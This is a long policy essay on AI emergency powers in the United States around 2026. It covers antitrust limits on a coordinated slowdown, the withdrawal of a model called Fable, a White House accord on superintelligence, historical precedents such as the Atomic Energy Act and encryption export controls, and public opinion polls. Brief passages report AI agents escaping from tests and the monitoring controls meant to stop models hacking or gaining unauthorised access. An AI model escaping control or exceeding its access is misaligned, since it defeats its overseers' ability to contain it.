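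That statement covers only part of what Amodei wants. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, developers can probably share reports of incidents, weaknesses in their models and ways to defend against misuse. Discussing planned abilities, release dates or spending on training is legally riskier. A company can therefore warn its rivals that agents have learned to escape from a certain kind of test, but proposing that they all wait six months before training anything larger is much riskier.

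Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable, but his remedy is incomplete. The companies' requests seem to have grown. According to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026), by early October some AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, which goes much further than a waiver for certain conversations. Yet if existing law allows only conversations, it does not solve the problem of a company that would pause if its rivals did.

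Congress or the government could offer developers several kinds of protection:

- **Guidance** would tell companies which kinds of cooperation the government does not plan to prosecute. The Justice Department has considered updating its guidance. Courts may find it persuasive, but private plaintiffs could still sue.
- **A review letter** from the Justice Department would say whether it intended to challenge one particular plan. It would not stop private lawsuits either.
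- **The National Cooperative Research and Production Act** limits damages for some registered joint projects. It was written for companies that want to develop something together, so it protects an agreement to delay development only in part.
- **An exemption by statute** could protect a slowdown fully. Senators tried to add one for AI to the annual defence bill, as Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported.

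The president might also be able to use emergency powers under the Defense Production Act, which gives competitors a defence against antitrust suits if the government approves their voluntary agreement. Nobody has tested whether an agreement to produce *less* could count as helping national defence. Using the act this way would give the companies their exception without a vote in Congress.

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) still asked contributors whether a coordinated slowdown needed special protection. A statute could remove much of the danger to competition if a public body, not the leading companies, set the pace of development and applied it only to the most powerful models. Developers would not need to agree among themselves because they would be obeying a law. The statute should also expire on a fixed date.

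### Blame, credit and discretion

Officials also face conflicting incentives. If Lutnick had left Fable on sale in June and hackers had used it to shut down a hospital, he would have had to explain why he ignored Amazon's warning. Withdrawing it was much less risky for him, because millions of users each lost a little and nobody could prove that the feared attack would not have happened. An official in his position has reason to act on a weak warning even if he does not want more power.

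Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009) compared American election results with spending on natural disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief but not for spending on preparation, although Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage. If voters treat AI the same way, politicians will gain more from a dramatic emergency order than from the hotlines, drills and inspectors that might make it unnecessary.

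However, a president also has a reason not to slow the whole industry. AI companies build data centres, employ people and hold up the stock market, so slowing them all could lose him more votes than he gained. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". An order against a single model does little economic harm, whereas a general slowdown could do a great deal. Self-interest would therefore lead to roughly what the administration did in 2026, when it acted sharply against one company after one alarm and asked the others to police themselves. But a government that sincerely thought China was the main danger would also avoid a general slowdown.

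Chip sales are a harder test of the race argument. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to approved Chinese buyers if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. If Chinese AI threatens the nation's survival, a quarter of the price is poor compensation for making it stronger. The administration argues that Chinese companies have less reason to develop their own chips if they depend on American ones. That might be true, but the revenue share doesn't serve that purpose. In November 2026, however, the Commerce Department tightened Chinese access to advanced chips just before Trump met Xi, when a concession might have been more convenient. Officials therefore seem to weigh the Chinese threat against money and diplomacy, which is normal in politics but hard to reconcile with calling the threat an emergency.

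Informal deals suit officials who want to prevent a disaster without slowing growth. They can announce an agreement within days, change its meaning later and avoid defending a rule in court. Companies can influence the terms and may escape a stricter law. Smaller competitors, customers and legislators lose the say they would have had in normal rulemaking.

### The voluntary review order

The clearest example is Trump's order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which invited developers to show the government their models before release. The order also told agencies to work with companies to protect computer systems and guard American technology against theft, according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026).

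Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all called the order an important step, Fortune (2026) reported, and the Democratic senator Mark Warner welcomed it with reservations. The companies' praise is consistent with any motive, because a voluntary review places little burden on a developer and lets it say that the government has seen its model.

Ten days later Commerce took Fable off the market. Developers learned that they could refuse a voluntary review, but that an official could then send them a letter threatening penalties. Kessler told Congress nearly the same thing in July. The government's best defence is that it needs some way to deal with a developer that ignores a real danger, and that it has used this power only once. But a company that cooperates because it fears such a letter is not really volunteering, and it cannot appeal against a request it was officially free to refuse.

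### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On September 29 Trump and the leaders of six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), each company agreed to four layers of protection:

- controls that watch models during training and use, and keep them from hacking or gaining access they should not have
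- an internal team that makes sure those controls work
- an independent outside auditor
- an independent committee of the board that hears from both the team and the auditor

These measures are useful, and a company that follows them should notice a group of escaping agents sooner than OpenAI did in July. But they do not limit how fast anyone may develop AI, and no official can penalise a company that ignores them. Trump called the arrangement "self-policing". The signatories said only that turning the steps into law might make sense "over time". Biden had brokered similar voluntary promises in 2023, when models were far weaker.

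The accord served both sides in December much as it had in September. The companies could cite it when legislators proposed something stricter, and Trump could say that he had dealt with the danger without slowing anyone down. It is also some evidence of sincere concern, since outside auditors and board committees cost money and create records that a court could later demand. The president's signature does not exempt the companies from the Sherman Act, and Crowell & Moring note that their promise to "meet regularly to establish standards" might itself raise antitrust concerns.

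On October 4 Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Ferguson of the FTC, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Clayton must plan responses to "SI-enabled threats" (Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*), and the Force as a whole must also keep America ahead in AI. It is supposed to consult AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

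On November 5 the Justice Department added a task force to work with Clayton against foreign states, criminals and fraudsters who might misuse American AI (Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026)). Woodward, the antitrust chief, is one of its two leaders. He and Ferguson can therefore decide whether to prosecute a joint slowdown while helping run the bodies that work with the companies on security. This might help them tell honest cooperation from a cartel. It also gives them considerable informal power, since a developer that wants a favorable answer about competition law has a reason to please them on everything else.

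In December 2026 the accord was still voluntary, and the Force had not yet delivered its report on the risks and opportunities of AI. The report is due around February 1, 2027, 120 days after the Force was created. By then the Democratic majorities elected in November will have taken their seats in Congress, and Engadget expects them to investigate the companies' dealings with the administration. Investigators could then demand internal emails and minutes from the companies and the administration.

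## What happened to the powers created in earlier emergencies

In December 2026 the Commerce Department could still send any AI developer a letter like the one that took Fable off the market, although the alarm behind that letter had passed by July. Sceptics expect this because they think a government that gains a power in a crisis seldom gives all of it back. Earlier emergencies are the best available test of this view.

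### The ratchet effect

The *ratchet effect* is the tendency of state power to grow in a crisis and shrink only partly afterwards. The economist Robert Higgs gave the idea its best-known form in his 1987 book *Crisis and Leviathan*. In his essay *Government Growth*, he distinguishes a government's size, usually measured by its spending, from its scope (how many matters it tries to control) and its power to coerce people. These can change separately, so after a war, soldiers may go home and spending may fall while wartime laws remain in force. Higgs points out that New York City's rent controls date from the Second World War.

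Higgs gives two reasons for the effect. Crisis measures leave behind laws and court rulings that later officials can build on. People also get used to the measures, and many Americans who had opposed big government in 1930 supported it after fifteen years of depression and war.

A power that disappeared along with its crisis would count against Higgs, and so would a government that grew just as much without the crisis. His own figures include such a government in Sweden, which stayed out of both world wars. US government spending rose from 7.5 percent of national output in 1913 to 27 percent in 1960. Swedish spending rose from 10.4 percent to 31 percent over the same years and later passed 60 percent, and war cannot explain most of that increase.

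Durevall and Henrekson (2010), in *The Futile Quest for a Grand Explanation of Long-run Government Expenditure*, tested whether government spending shows a ratchet effect, rising as a share of the economy in bad times and not falling all the way back in good ones. They used Swedish and British figures going back to the early nineteenth century and found some sign of the effect between the world wars. Spending in Britain after 1948 also grew unevenly, but the fast growth came in good times. They conclude that the ratchet effect is not a general cause of the growth of government spending.

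Legal powers may follow a different pattern because they cost almost nothing to keep. A government that wants to cut taxes has a reason to shrink its army but no reason to repeal a statute it might want again. Whether emergency powers last therefore has to be checked case by case.

### The Atomic Energy Act

The 2023 extinction statement lists the risk from AI alongside nuclear war, and the US-China commission asked for a new Manhattan Project. The original was a huge, exceptional measure that the US Army ran in secret, and only a handful of members of Congress knew what they were funding.

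After the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945, the War Department wanted Congress to quickly pass a law giving military officers a large role in running atomic energy. Many of the scientists who had built the bomb lobbied against it. Congress held hearings and passed a different law, the Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed on August 1, 1946. It put a new Atomic Energy Commission under five civilians appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. A joint committee of Congress supervised them.

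This was a return to normal rules in procedure but not in content. Under the law, the government would own all the material that could fuel a bomb and almost every plant that made it. No company could own a reactor or patent a weapon, and the law had no sunset clause.

US officials normally classify only information that the government produced or paid for. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricted all information about making atomic weapons, producing the material for them or using that material to generate power, until the Atomic Energy Commission released it. A physicist with no government job, funding or clearance could be forbidden to publish their own idea. Lawyers call such information "born secret". Anyone who passed it on to harm the United States could face the death penalty.

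Despite the secrecy, the American monopoly on the bomb ended in August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own, developed partly with designs that spies had stolen during the war. The act also cut off Britain, a partner in the wartime project, which built its own bomb and tested it in 1952. Secrecy may have held back countries with fewer spies and physicists, but this can't be tested.

The best-known court test came in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a small magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had pieced it together from public sources and interviews. A federal judge temporarily blocked publication, which American judges almost never do. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed a letter with similar information. No higher court decided whether the government may control an idea in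 this way, and the rule is still law.

Congress loosened other parts of the monopoly in 1954, when it rewrote the act to let companies build and run reactors under a licence and patent their civilian inventions. The government kept ownership of the fuel for another ten years. The new law left the commission with the conflicting jobs of promoting the nuclear industry and policing its safety, so Congress split the commission up in 1974. The Super Intelligence Force has a similar conflict, because it has to respond to dangers from AI and also keep America ahead in it.

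One exception from the period has hardly changed. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but a president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent. The usual justification is that a missile could arrive in about half an hour, too soon for a debate. Yet the same authority covers a first strike, when the president might have weeks to decide. Anyone who drafts an AI shutdown power and justifies it by the need for speed could avoid that mistake by limiting the power to cases where waiting would defeat its purpose.

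### The Baruch Plan

While Congress debated the domestic law, the United States proposed to other countries that it give up its atomic monopoly. A government report of March 1946, written with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, recommended an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and its most dangerous plants. Its reasoning was that inspectors would struggle to tell a peaceful enrichment plant from a military one, but if no country was allowed any such plant, finding one would be enough of a warning.

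Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman chose to present the plan to the United Nations that June, added two conditions. Violators would face punishment that no great power could veto, and the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and the controls set up afterward. In December the UN's atomic energy commission backed the American plan ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan failed in the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

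Historians still argue over whether any version could have succeeded. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb and had little reason to let inspectors in while only the Americans had one. American officials had little reason to disarm on trust. Any AI treaty would raise the same dispute over who moves first. A cap on training runs would preserve the leader's advantage if it bound both sides at the same time, and would let the follower catch up if the leader had to stop earlier.

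Governments later limited nuclear weapons through ordinary treaties. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most states promised not to acquire them, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspects civilian nuclear plants. This supports advocates of a halt who say that treaties and inspection can work. But the United States and the Soviet Union accepted limits on their own missiles only in 1972, when each had thousands of warheads. People who think humanity may not survive the first superintelligence would need an agreement before it is built.

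### The missile gap

In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched Sputnik, the first satellite. Many Americans concluded that the United States had fallen behind. In August 1958 US intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. Journalists and senators gave higher estimates, and John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign.

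| Who gave the figure | Soviet intercontinental missiles in about 1961 |
|---|---|
| The columnist Joseph Alsop, in 1958 | 1,000 |
| US intelligence agencies, in August 1958 | As many as 500 |
| US intelligence agencies, in September 1961 | 10 to 25 |
| Actually ready to launch, by later accounts | About 4 |

The United States had several dozen at the time. There was a gap, but in its own favour.

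Some of the people who gave the high figures believed them. The 1958 estimate described what Soviet factories could build, and officials and journalists came to treat it as a forecast of what the factories would build. Soviet leaders encouraged the mistake by boasting. The US Air Force wanted more missiles and tended to believe the larger numbers. Photographs from spy planes made President Eisenhower doubt the missile gap, but they covered only part of the Soviet Union, and he could not show them to the public without revealing the flights. Satellite pictures settled the question in 1961.

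Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters within weeks of taking office that there was probably no missile gap, but the administration enlarged the missile force anyway and eventually settled on 1,000 of the new Minuteman missiles. Supporters of the build-up could say that the Soviet Union did build a huge force by the end of the decade. Critics reply that it did so partly because of the American build-up.

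Officials who assess a secret Chinese AI programme face the same temptation to count what China could do, and satellites cannot photograph a model's abilities. The fear can still be right. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, earlier than most Western scientists had expected.

### The steel mills

In April 1952, with American troops fighting in Korea, the country's steelworkers were about to strike. Truman told his commerce secretary to take over most of the steel mills and keep them running. He said a stoppage would endanger the soldiers. The companies sued at once, and on June 2 the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three.

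Justice Hugo Black's opinion held that a president's orders need authority from Congress or the Constitution, and that Truman had neither. In 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes and had decided against it. It instead let them seek a court order delaying a strike for 80 days. Truman had declined to use this power because the union had already voluntarily waited longer than that.

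Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result and warned that "emergency powers would tend to kindle emergencies". *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) notes that Chief Justice John Roberts echoed the warning in February 2026, when the Court struck down the global tariffs Trump had imposed under an emergency law.

Truman gave the mills back on the day of the ruling. The workers then struck for 53 days, and the war continued. He had exaggerated how soon a strike would be disastrous, although the strike did delay some military production. The seizure lasted eight weeks and is a clear case of a court ending an exceptional measure. But the ruling is less helpful against today's emergency powers, because Congress has granted most of them in advance.

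### Encryption

The closest precedent for controlling software is the US government's control of encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s the government treated strong encryption software as a weapon, listing it with missiles under its export rules. Intelligence agencies feared losing the ability to read foreign messages. Companies could generally export only weak versions, with 40-bit keys.

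Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possibilities as a 40-bit one. Even so, in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days.

The export controls also failed to keep encryption software in the country. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP, which soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and brought no charges. His supporters printed the program's source code as a book. The export rules did not cover books, so people overseas could buy it, scan the pages and rebuild the software.

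In 1996 President Clinton took commercial encryption off the weapons list and gave the Commerce Department control of its export. He acted under a national emergency declared two years earlier because Congress had let the main export-control statute expire. In January 2000 his administration allowed companies to export most commercial encryption of any strength after a single technical review. Software firms had complained for years that foreign rivals were taking their customers, online shops needed strong encryption, and a federal appeals panel had found that the controls on source code violated freedom of speech.

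Most of the restriction ended within a decade, though some review and reporting duties remain. It was unusually easy to reverse because large companies were losing money because of it and everyone could see that it had stopped working.

### Surveillance after September 2001

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Legislators who worried about its surveillance powers secured a sunset clause under which sixteen provisions would expire at the end of 2005. Congress later made fourteen of them permanent.

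The most disputed of the surviving powers let investigators demand business records. The National Security Agency secretly used it to collect records of who called whom, when and for how long, for nearly every phone call in the United States. Congress renewed the provision several times, and most of the public learned what it allowed only when Edward Snowden, a contractor for the agency, leaked documents in 2013. A government oversight board reported the next year that it had found no case in which the bulk collection made a concrete difference to stopping a terrorist threat. Congress ended the collection in 2015. The expanded records power and two others lapsed in March 2020, when the House and Senate could not agree on a renewal.

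The sunset clause eventually worked, but only after the leak had given legislators the facts. Repeated votes are a weak safeguard when legislators do not know how officials use the power. Ackerman's opposition-led committees are meant to keep them informed.

Congress instead wrote another emergency programme into ordinary law. After the September 11th attacks, President Bush secretly let the National Security Agency intercept some international communications without the warrants that the law required. After newspapers revealed this, Congress changed the law, and in 2008 it passed Section 702, which lets the government collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies. Section 702 also has an expiry date, which Congress has repeatedly postponed. In April 2026 House Republican leaders proposed a further 18 months, saying that Congress had made 56 reforms to the law in 2024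 and that spies and terrorists still threatened the country (EIN Presswire's *The Leader’s Floor Lookout* (2026)).

### The pandemic

In the spring of 2020, 99 governments declared states of emergency over Covid-19. *The Bound Executive*, a survey of more than a hundred countries, found that courts, legislatures and regional governments often restrained national leaders, whom many observers had expected to rule almost unchecked.

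American states limited their governors' emergency powers in several ways, which Frazier describes in his Cato Institute essay. Michigan's supreme court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor prolong an emergency indefinitely. Pennsylvania's voters amended their constitution in 2021 to end declarations after 21 days unless the legislature extends them. Kentucky and Ohio also passed limits. Frazier's complaint about partisanship fits Michigan, Pennsylvania and Kentucky, where Republican legislators opposed Democratic governors. In Ohio, though, a Republican legislature overrode a Republican governor's veto.

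These states ended up with less emergency power than before the crisis, which is the opposite of a ratchet. The powers had affected almost everyone, closing schools, churches and shops, so millions of people had a reason to object. Controls on a few AI companies would be much less visible to voters.

The federal emergency lasted just over three years, until Congress ended it in April 2023. By then officials had used it for purposes only loosely related to the virus. As Diamond recalls, President Biden relied on it when he tried to cancel more than $400 billion of student debt, but the Supreme Court stopped him.

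### A moratorium and an emergency that ended

In July 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. They feared creating, for example, a common gut bacterium carrying cancer genes. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California the following February and replaced the moratorium with graded precautions. Experiments that might be more dangerous would need stronger containment, from ordinary laboratory practice up to sealed rooms and microbes too weak to survive outside. The US National Institutes of Health turned these precautions into guidelines in 1976, so ordinary administration had replaced the halt on research in about two years. The agency relaxed the guidelines over the next few years as experiments proved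 safer than many had feared.

Advocates of an AI pause often cite Asilomar, which shows that a moratorium can end once people have learned enough to replace it. Conditions were favorable, however, because few laboratories could do the work, most relied on public grants that a funding agency could withdraw, and the biotechnology industry barely existed. In 2026, by contrast, frontier AI developers had tens of billions of dollars in annual revenue at stake. The biologists also paused voluntarily, so no official gained a power they might want to keep.

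The swine flu emergency is an example of a government power that ended on time. On October 23, 2009, President Obama declared a national emergency over the H1N1 virus, which let hospitals skip some federal rules so that they could, for example, treat flu patients in tents away from other patients. According to the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026), no president renewed or formally ended the emergency, so by law it would have expired after a year. The pandemic had faded by then, and no agency, company or voter had much to gain from prolonging the emergency.

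### The National Emergencies Act

That expiry rule comes from the National Emergencies Act of 1976. A Senate committee had found that four old emergencies were still in effect, including one that Franklin Roosevelt declared over the banks in 1933 (Little, History Channel website). Congress ended them and required presidents to announce new ones publicly. Many other laws, rather than the act itself, set out what an emergency allows (The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*).

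The Brennan Center lists 91 emergencies declared between the act's passage and June 24, 2026. At least 47 were still in force on that date, and the status of several others is unclear. The Cato Institute has counted 50. The oldest dates from November 1979, when President Carter froze Iranian government property during the hostage crisis.

The total overstates how much of American life runs on emergency rules. Most of these declarations support sanctions on foreign governments, companies or individuals. More than a third of all the declarations had formally ended, including the one over South Africa, which the president lifted in 1991 as apartheid was being dismantled. But sanctions that last for decades are ordinary foreign policy, which Congress could authorise through normal legislation.

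An emergency may continue even after Congress passes an ordinary law to replace it. When the export-control statute expired again in August 2001, President Bush declared another emergency to keep the rules in force. Congress passed a permanent replacement in 2018, which Lutnick later used against Anthropic. Trump still renewed the 2001 emergency in August 2025.

In September 2026, Trump renewed the emergency that Bush declared three days after the attacks of 2001, extending it into a twenty-sixth year. Julie Myers Wood, who worked on the related financial sanctions as a Treasury official, wrote that "letting the authority lapse was unthinkable and reopening it was problematic" (Truthout's *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*). Renewing an emergency is safer for an official than ending it, because whoever ended it would get the blame for the next attack.

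The 1976 act was supposed to prevent this. Congress could originally end an emergency by a simple majority of both houses, without the president's signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that such vetoes by Congress were unconstitutional. Congress now needs the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses. In 2019 it voted twice to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, and he vetoed both resolutions.

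Presidents have lately used emergencies more at home. Diamond counted orders and proclamations that mention an emergency, excluding those under the main sanctions law. In the first year of his second term, Trump issued about as many as any other recent president did in a whole presidency. The increase is too large to be an accident of wording, although counting mentions is a crude measure and Diamond works for a centre that studies how to challenge emergency actions on energy and the environment. In *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* (November 2026), Somin urged Congress to begin limiting the powers. Any president is likely to veto such a bill.

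### Evidence from other countries

Famous cases are a biased sample because people forget the powers that quietly lapsed. Studies of many countries can reduce this bias. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) examined 853 emergency declarations and identified 115, about 13 percent, as unlawful. Autocratic governments broke their constitutions more often than democratic governments did.

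They also found that emergencies were more likely to be unlawful where a second chamber of parliament had to approve them. This could be because strict rules tempt leaders to cheat, or simply because a rule with more steps can be broken in more ways and a country with no such rule cannot violate it.

Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt have also asked whether emergency powers save lives in natural disasters. They used up to 1,511 yearly observations from up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011. They scored each constitution from 0 to 1 on how easily the government could declare an emergency, and again on how much power it gained by doing so, such as the right to censor the press, seize property, suspend civil rights or dissolve parliament. They then compared deaths in disasters that affected similar numbers of people.

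Countries whose constitutions gave the government more power had more deaths. The link was strongest for the power to suspend rights. How easily a government could declare an emergency made no clear difference overall.

This finding is evidence against the assumption that more power means a better response, but it does not prove that the powers cause deaths. Earthquakes strike regardless of a country's constitution, but constitutions are not assigned at random, so other differences between countries could explain the link. For example, a country with a history of coups may have both sweeping emergency powers and badly built houses. Bjørnskov and Voigt adjusted for income, population, type of government and other factors, but no such list can be complete. They also found that the link was about the same whether or not the government had declared an emergency. If the powers themselves caused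 deaths, one would expect a stronger link where governments used them, although the estimates for declared emergencies are imprecise.

Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney found in 2020 that democracies were 75 percent more likely to decline during a state of emergency than at other times. Here too, the crisis that led to the declaration may itself have weakened the democracy. Neither study measures how long particular powers survive, which is what the ratchet effect is about.

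### How far the precedents fit AI

The US government could monopolise atomic energy in 1946 because it had built and already owned the industry. In AI, private companies own the models and most of the computers, and employ the people who know how they work. A president who tried to take all this over without a clear statute would face the Supreme Court's 1952 ruling against Truman's seizure of the steel mills.

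Private owners can also sue and lobby, which helped to end both the steel seizure and the encryption controls. That should make AI powers easier to reverse than the nuclear ones, but only if the owners are willing to challenge the government. The steel companies went to court within hours. In June 2026 Anthropic negotiated with the administration and thanked it, and a customer sued instead. A developer that needs the government's goodwill for licences and contracts may prefer a private deal that leaves the power in place.

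AI is also harder to keep secret than nuclear weapons. Uranium is heavy, scarce and radioactive, and an inspector can weigh it. A thief can copy a model's weights without removing the original, and once the weights are on the internet no government can recall them. In this respect AI is more like encryption than the bomb. But the encryption program PGP fitted in a book and ran on a home computer, while a frontier model needs expensive specialised chips.

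An order to withdraw a model may not work for long, even if it works at first, as it did with Fable. If Chinese developers trail by about seven months, a control on one American model loses much of its value within a year. Controls on chips could last longer because chips, like uranium, are physical goods that few plants can produce. A rule against spreading ideas would probably do worst, since researchers at many companies and universities work on similar methods, and any of them might work out a restricted idea independently, as Morland did with the hydrogen bomb. An emergency order about a particular model should therefore expire within months, because after that it would mostly burden the company that obeyed it.

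AI also lacks a clear end point like the fall in cases that let the swine flu emergency lapse, or the end of a war. AI systems will probably keep becoming more capable, so an official could say each year that the danger had grown, much as presidents have said of terrorism since 2001. Setting in advance the level of ability at which a model counts as dangerous would make that harder. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* points out that Trump's order of June 2, 2026 gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test for setting that level in cybersecurity. The Commerce Department acted against Fable well before that deadline.

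## Whether emergency language changes opinion and policy

Campaigners for a halt and advocates of a race both hope that talk of an emergency will win support. Sceptics fear it will be too persuasive, and others want emergency powers defined before a panic. All of them assume that emergency language persuades people, and researchers have tested parts of that assumption.

### What extinction headlines do to readers

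The most detailed test is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). The two University of Zurich political scientists ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 to find out whether warnings of extinction distract people from the harms AI causes now. The experiments had 9,300 participants in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about present harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing.

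Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes. In the later studies, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The table compares people who read the extinction headlines with the control group. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the many hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested.

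| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Difference | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's ability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
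| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines raised belief in AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, the same average change as if one reader in four had moved up a full point and the rest had not moved. The best evidence for distraction is a drop of 0.42 in Study 2, which narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level. But Study 3, which was larger and had every participant rate every statement, found no drop. Even people who had just read about extinction thought present harms were more likely than a catastrophe.

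This is good evidence against the idea that readers who learn about extinction risk stop caring about bias or job losses, but it is weaker evidence about the effect on institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people come to see AI as human, describes the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question.

The participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research, and they read a handful of headlines once. Years of news coverage might have a larger effect, or people might get used to it. Hoes and Gilardi also asked about support for AI governance and signing a petition for responsible AI, but they report no results for either in the article's main text.

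Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) that extinction messages have failed to produce sustained mobilisation. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth and cannot see how the danger relates to their own lives. They say concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health, and they tested this on 1,063 people. Their argument is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's result, since people can come to believe in a danger without seeing anything they can do about it.

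A talk can also strengthen the views of people who already agree. At the Harvard event on existential risk, 89 attendees answered the same questions before and after. Agreement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93 to 96 percent, while strong agreement rose from 73 to 85 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. The attendees had chosen to come, and the study had no comparison group. In earlier surveys with the same wording, 70 percent of American voters and about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates agreed.

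None of these studies measured support for suspending normal rules, and none compared a warning of extinction with the race argument. A researcher could test both at once by showing one group a warning about extinction, another a warning about China and a third nothing. The researcher would ask half of each group whether Congress should pass a law to shut down dangerous models, and the other half whether the president should be able to shut them down without one. If emergency language makes people more willing to bypass Congress, the gap between the two halves should be smaller in the groups that read a warning.

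### Worry that few voters act on

In September 2026, just after Amodei had called for a slowdown, the news outlet POLITICO and the research firm Public First polled 2,064 American adults online. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17 percent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. POLITICO reported this as "63% of Americans say AI could destroy humanity one day", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. That figure combines all three groups, and about two fifths of the people in it chose "moderate", which could mean one chance in three or one in a hundred.

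The figure is also close to the result of a May 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll. *Most Americans see A.I. as an existential threat* (Meyer, 2023) reports that 61 percent in that poll agreed that AI could threaten humanity and 22 percent disagreed. Support for a pause may even have fallen. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports that about 60 percent backed a six-month pause in 2023. In the September 2026 poll, 48 percent backed a pause and 31 percent preferred to continue. The questions differed, so small changes mean little, but three years of increasingly urgent warnings have not produced an obvious surge in concern or in support for a pause.

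The average may hide movement in particular groups. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42 to 61 percent, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. If warnings alone drove opinion, both groups should have become more concerned. Perhaps conservatives trusted a president who wanted to win the AI race, while liberals came to distrust an industry close to him. Present harms matter too. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that Americans were already turning against AI over jobs, electricity bills and data centres well before extinction became a mainstream subject.

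Few voters treat the danger as urgent. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May and June 2026. Twenty-seven percent said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who expected extinction left AI out of their top two. Some may think extinction is far off or that nothing can be done, and others may have given a dramatic answer because answering a poll has no consequences. Advocates of exceptional measures therefore cannot assume that people who say they expect extinction will support those measures.

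### Support for rules

Many Americans want more regulation of AI. In a nationally representative survey of 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65 percent thought the government had done too little. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) shows that how much regulation people say they want depends heavily on the alternatives they are offered. The institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in online panels on June 10 and 11 and reported a margin of error of 4.2 percentage points.

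| Choice offered | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% |
| A ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
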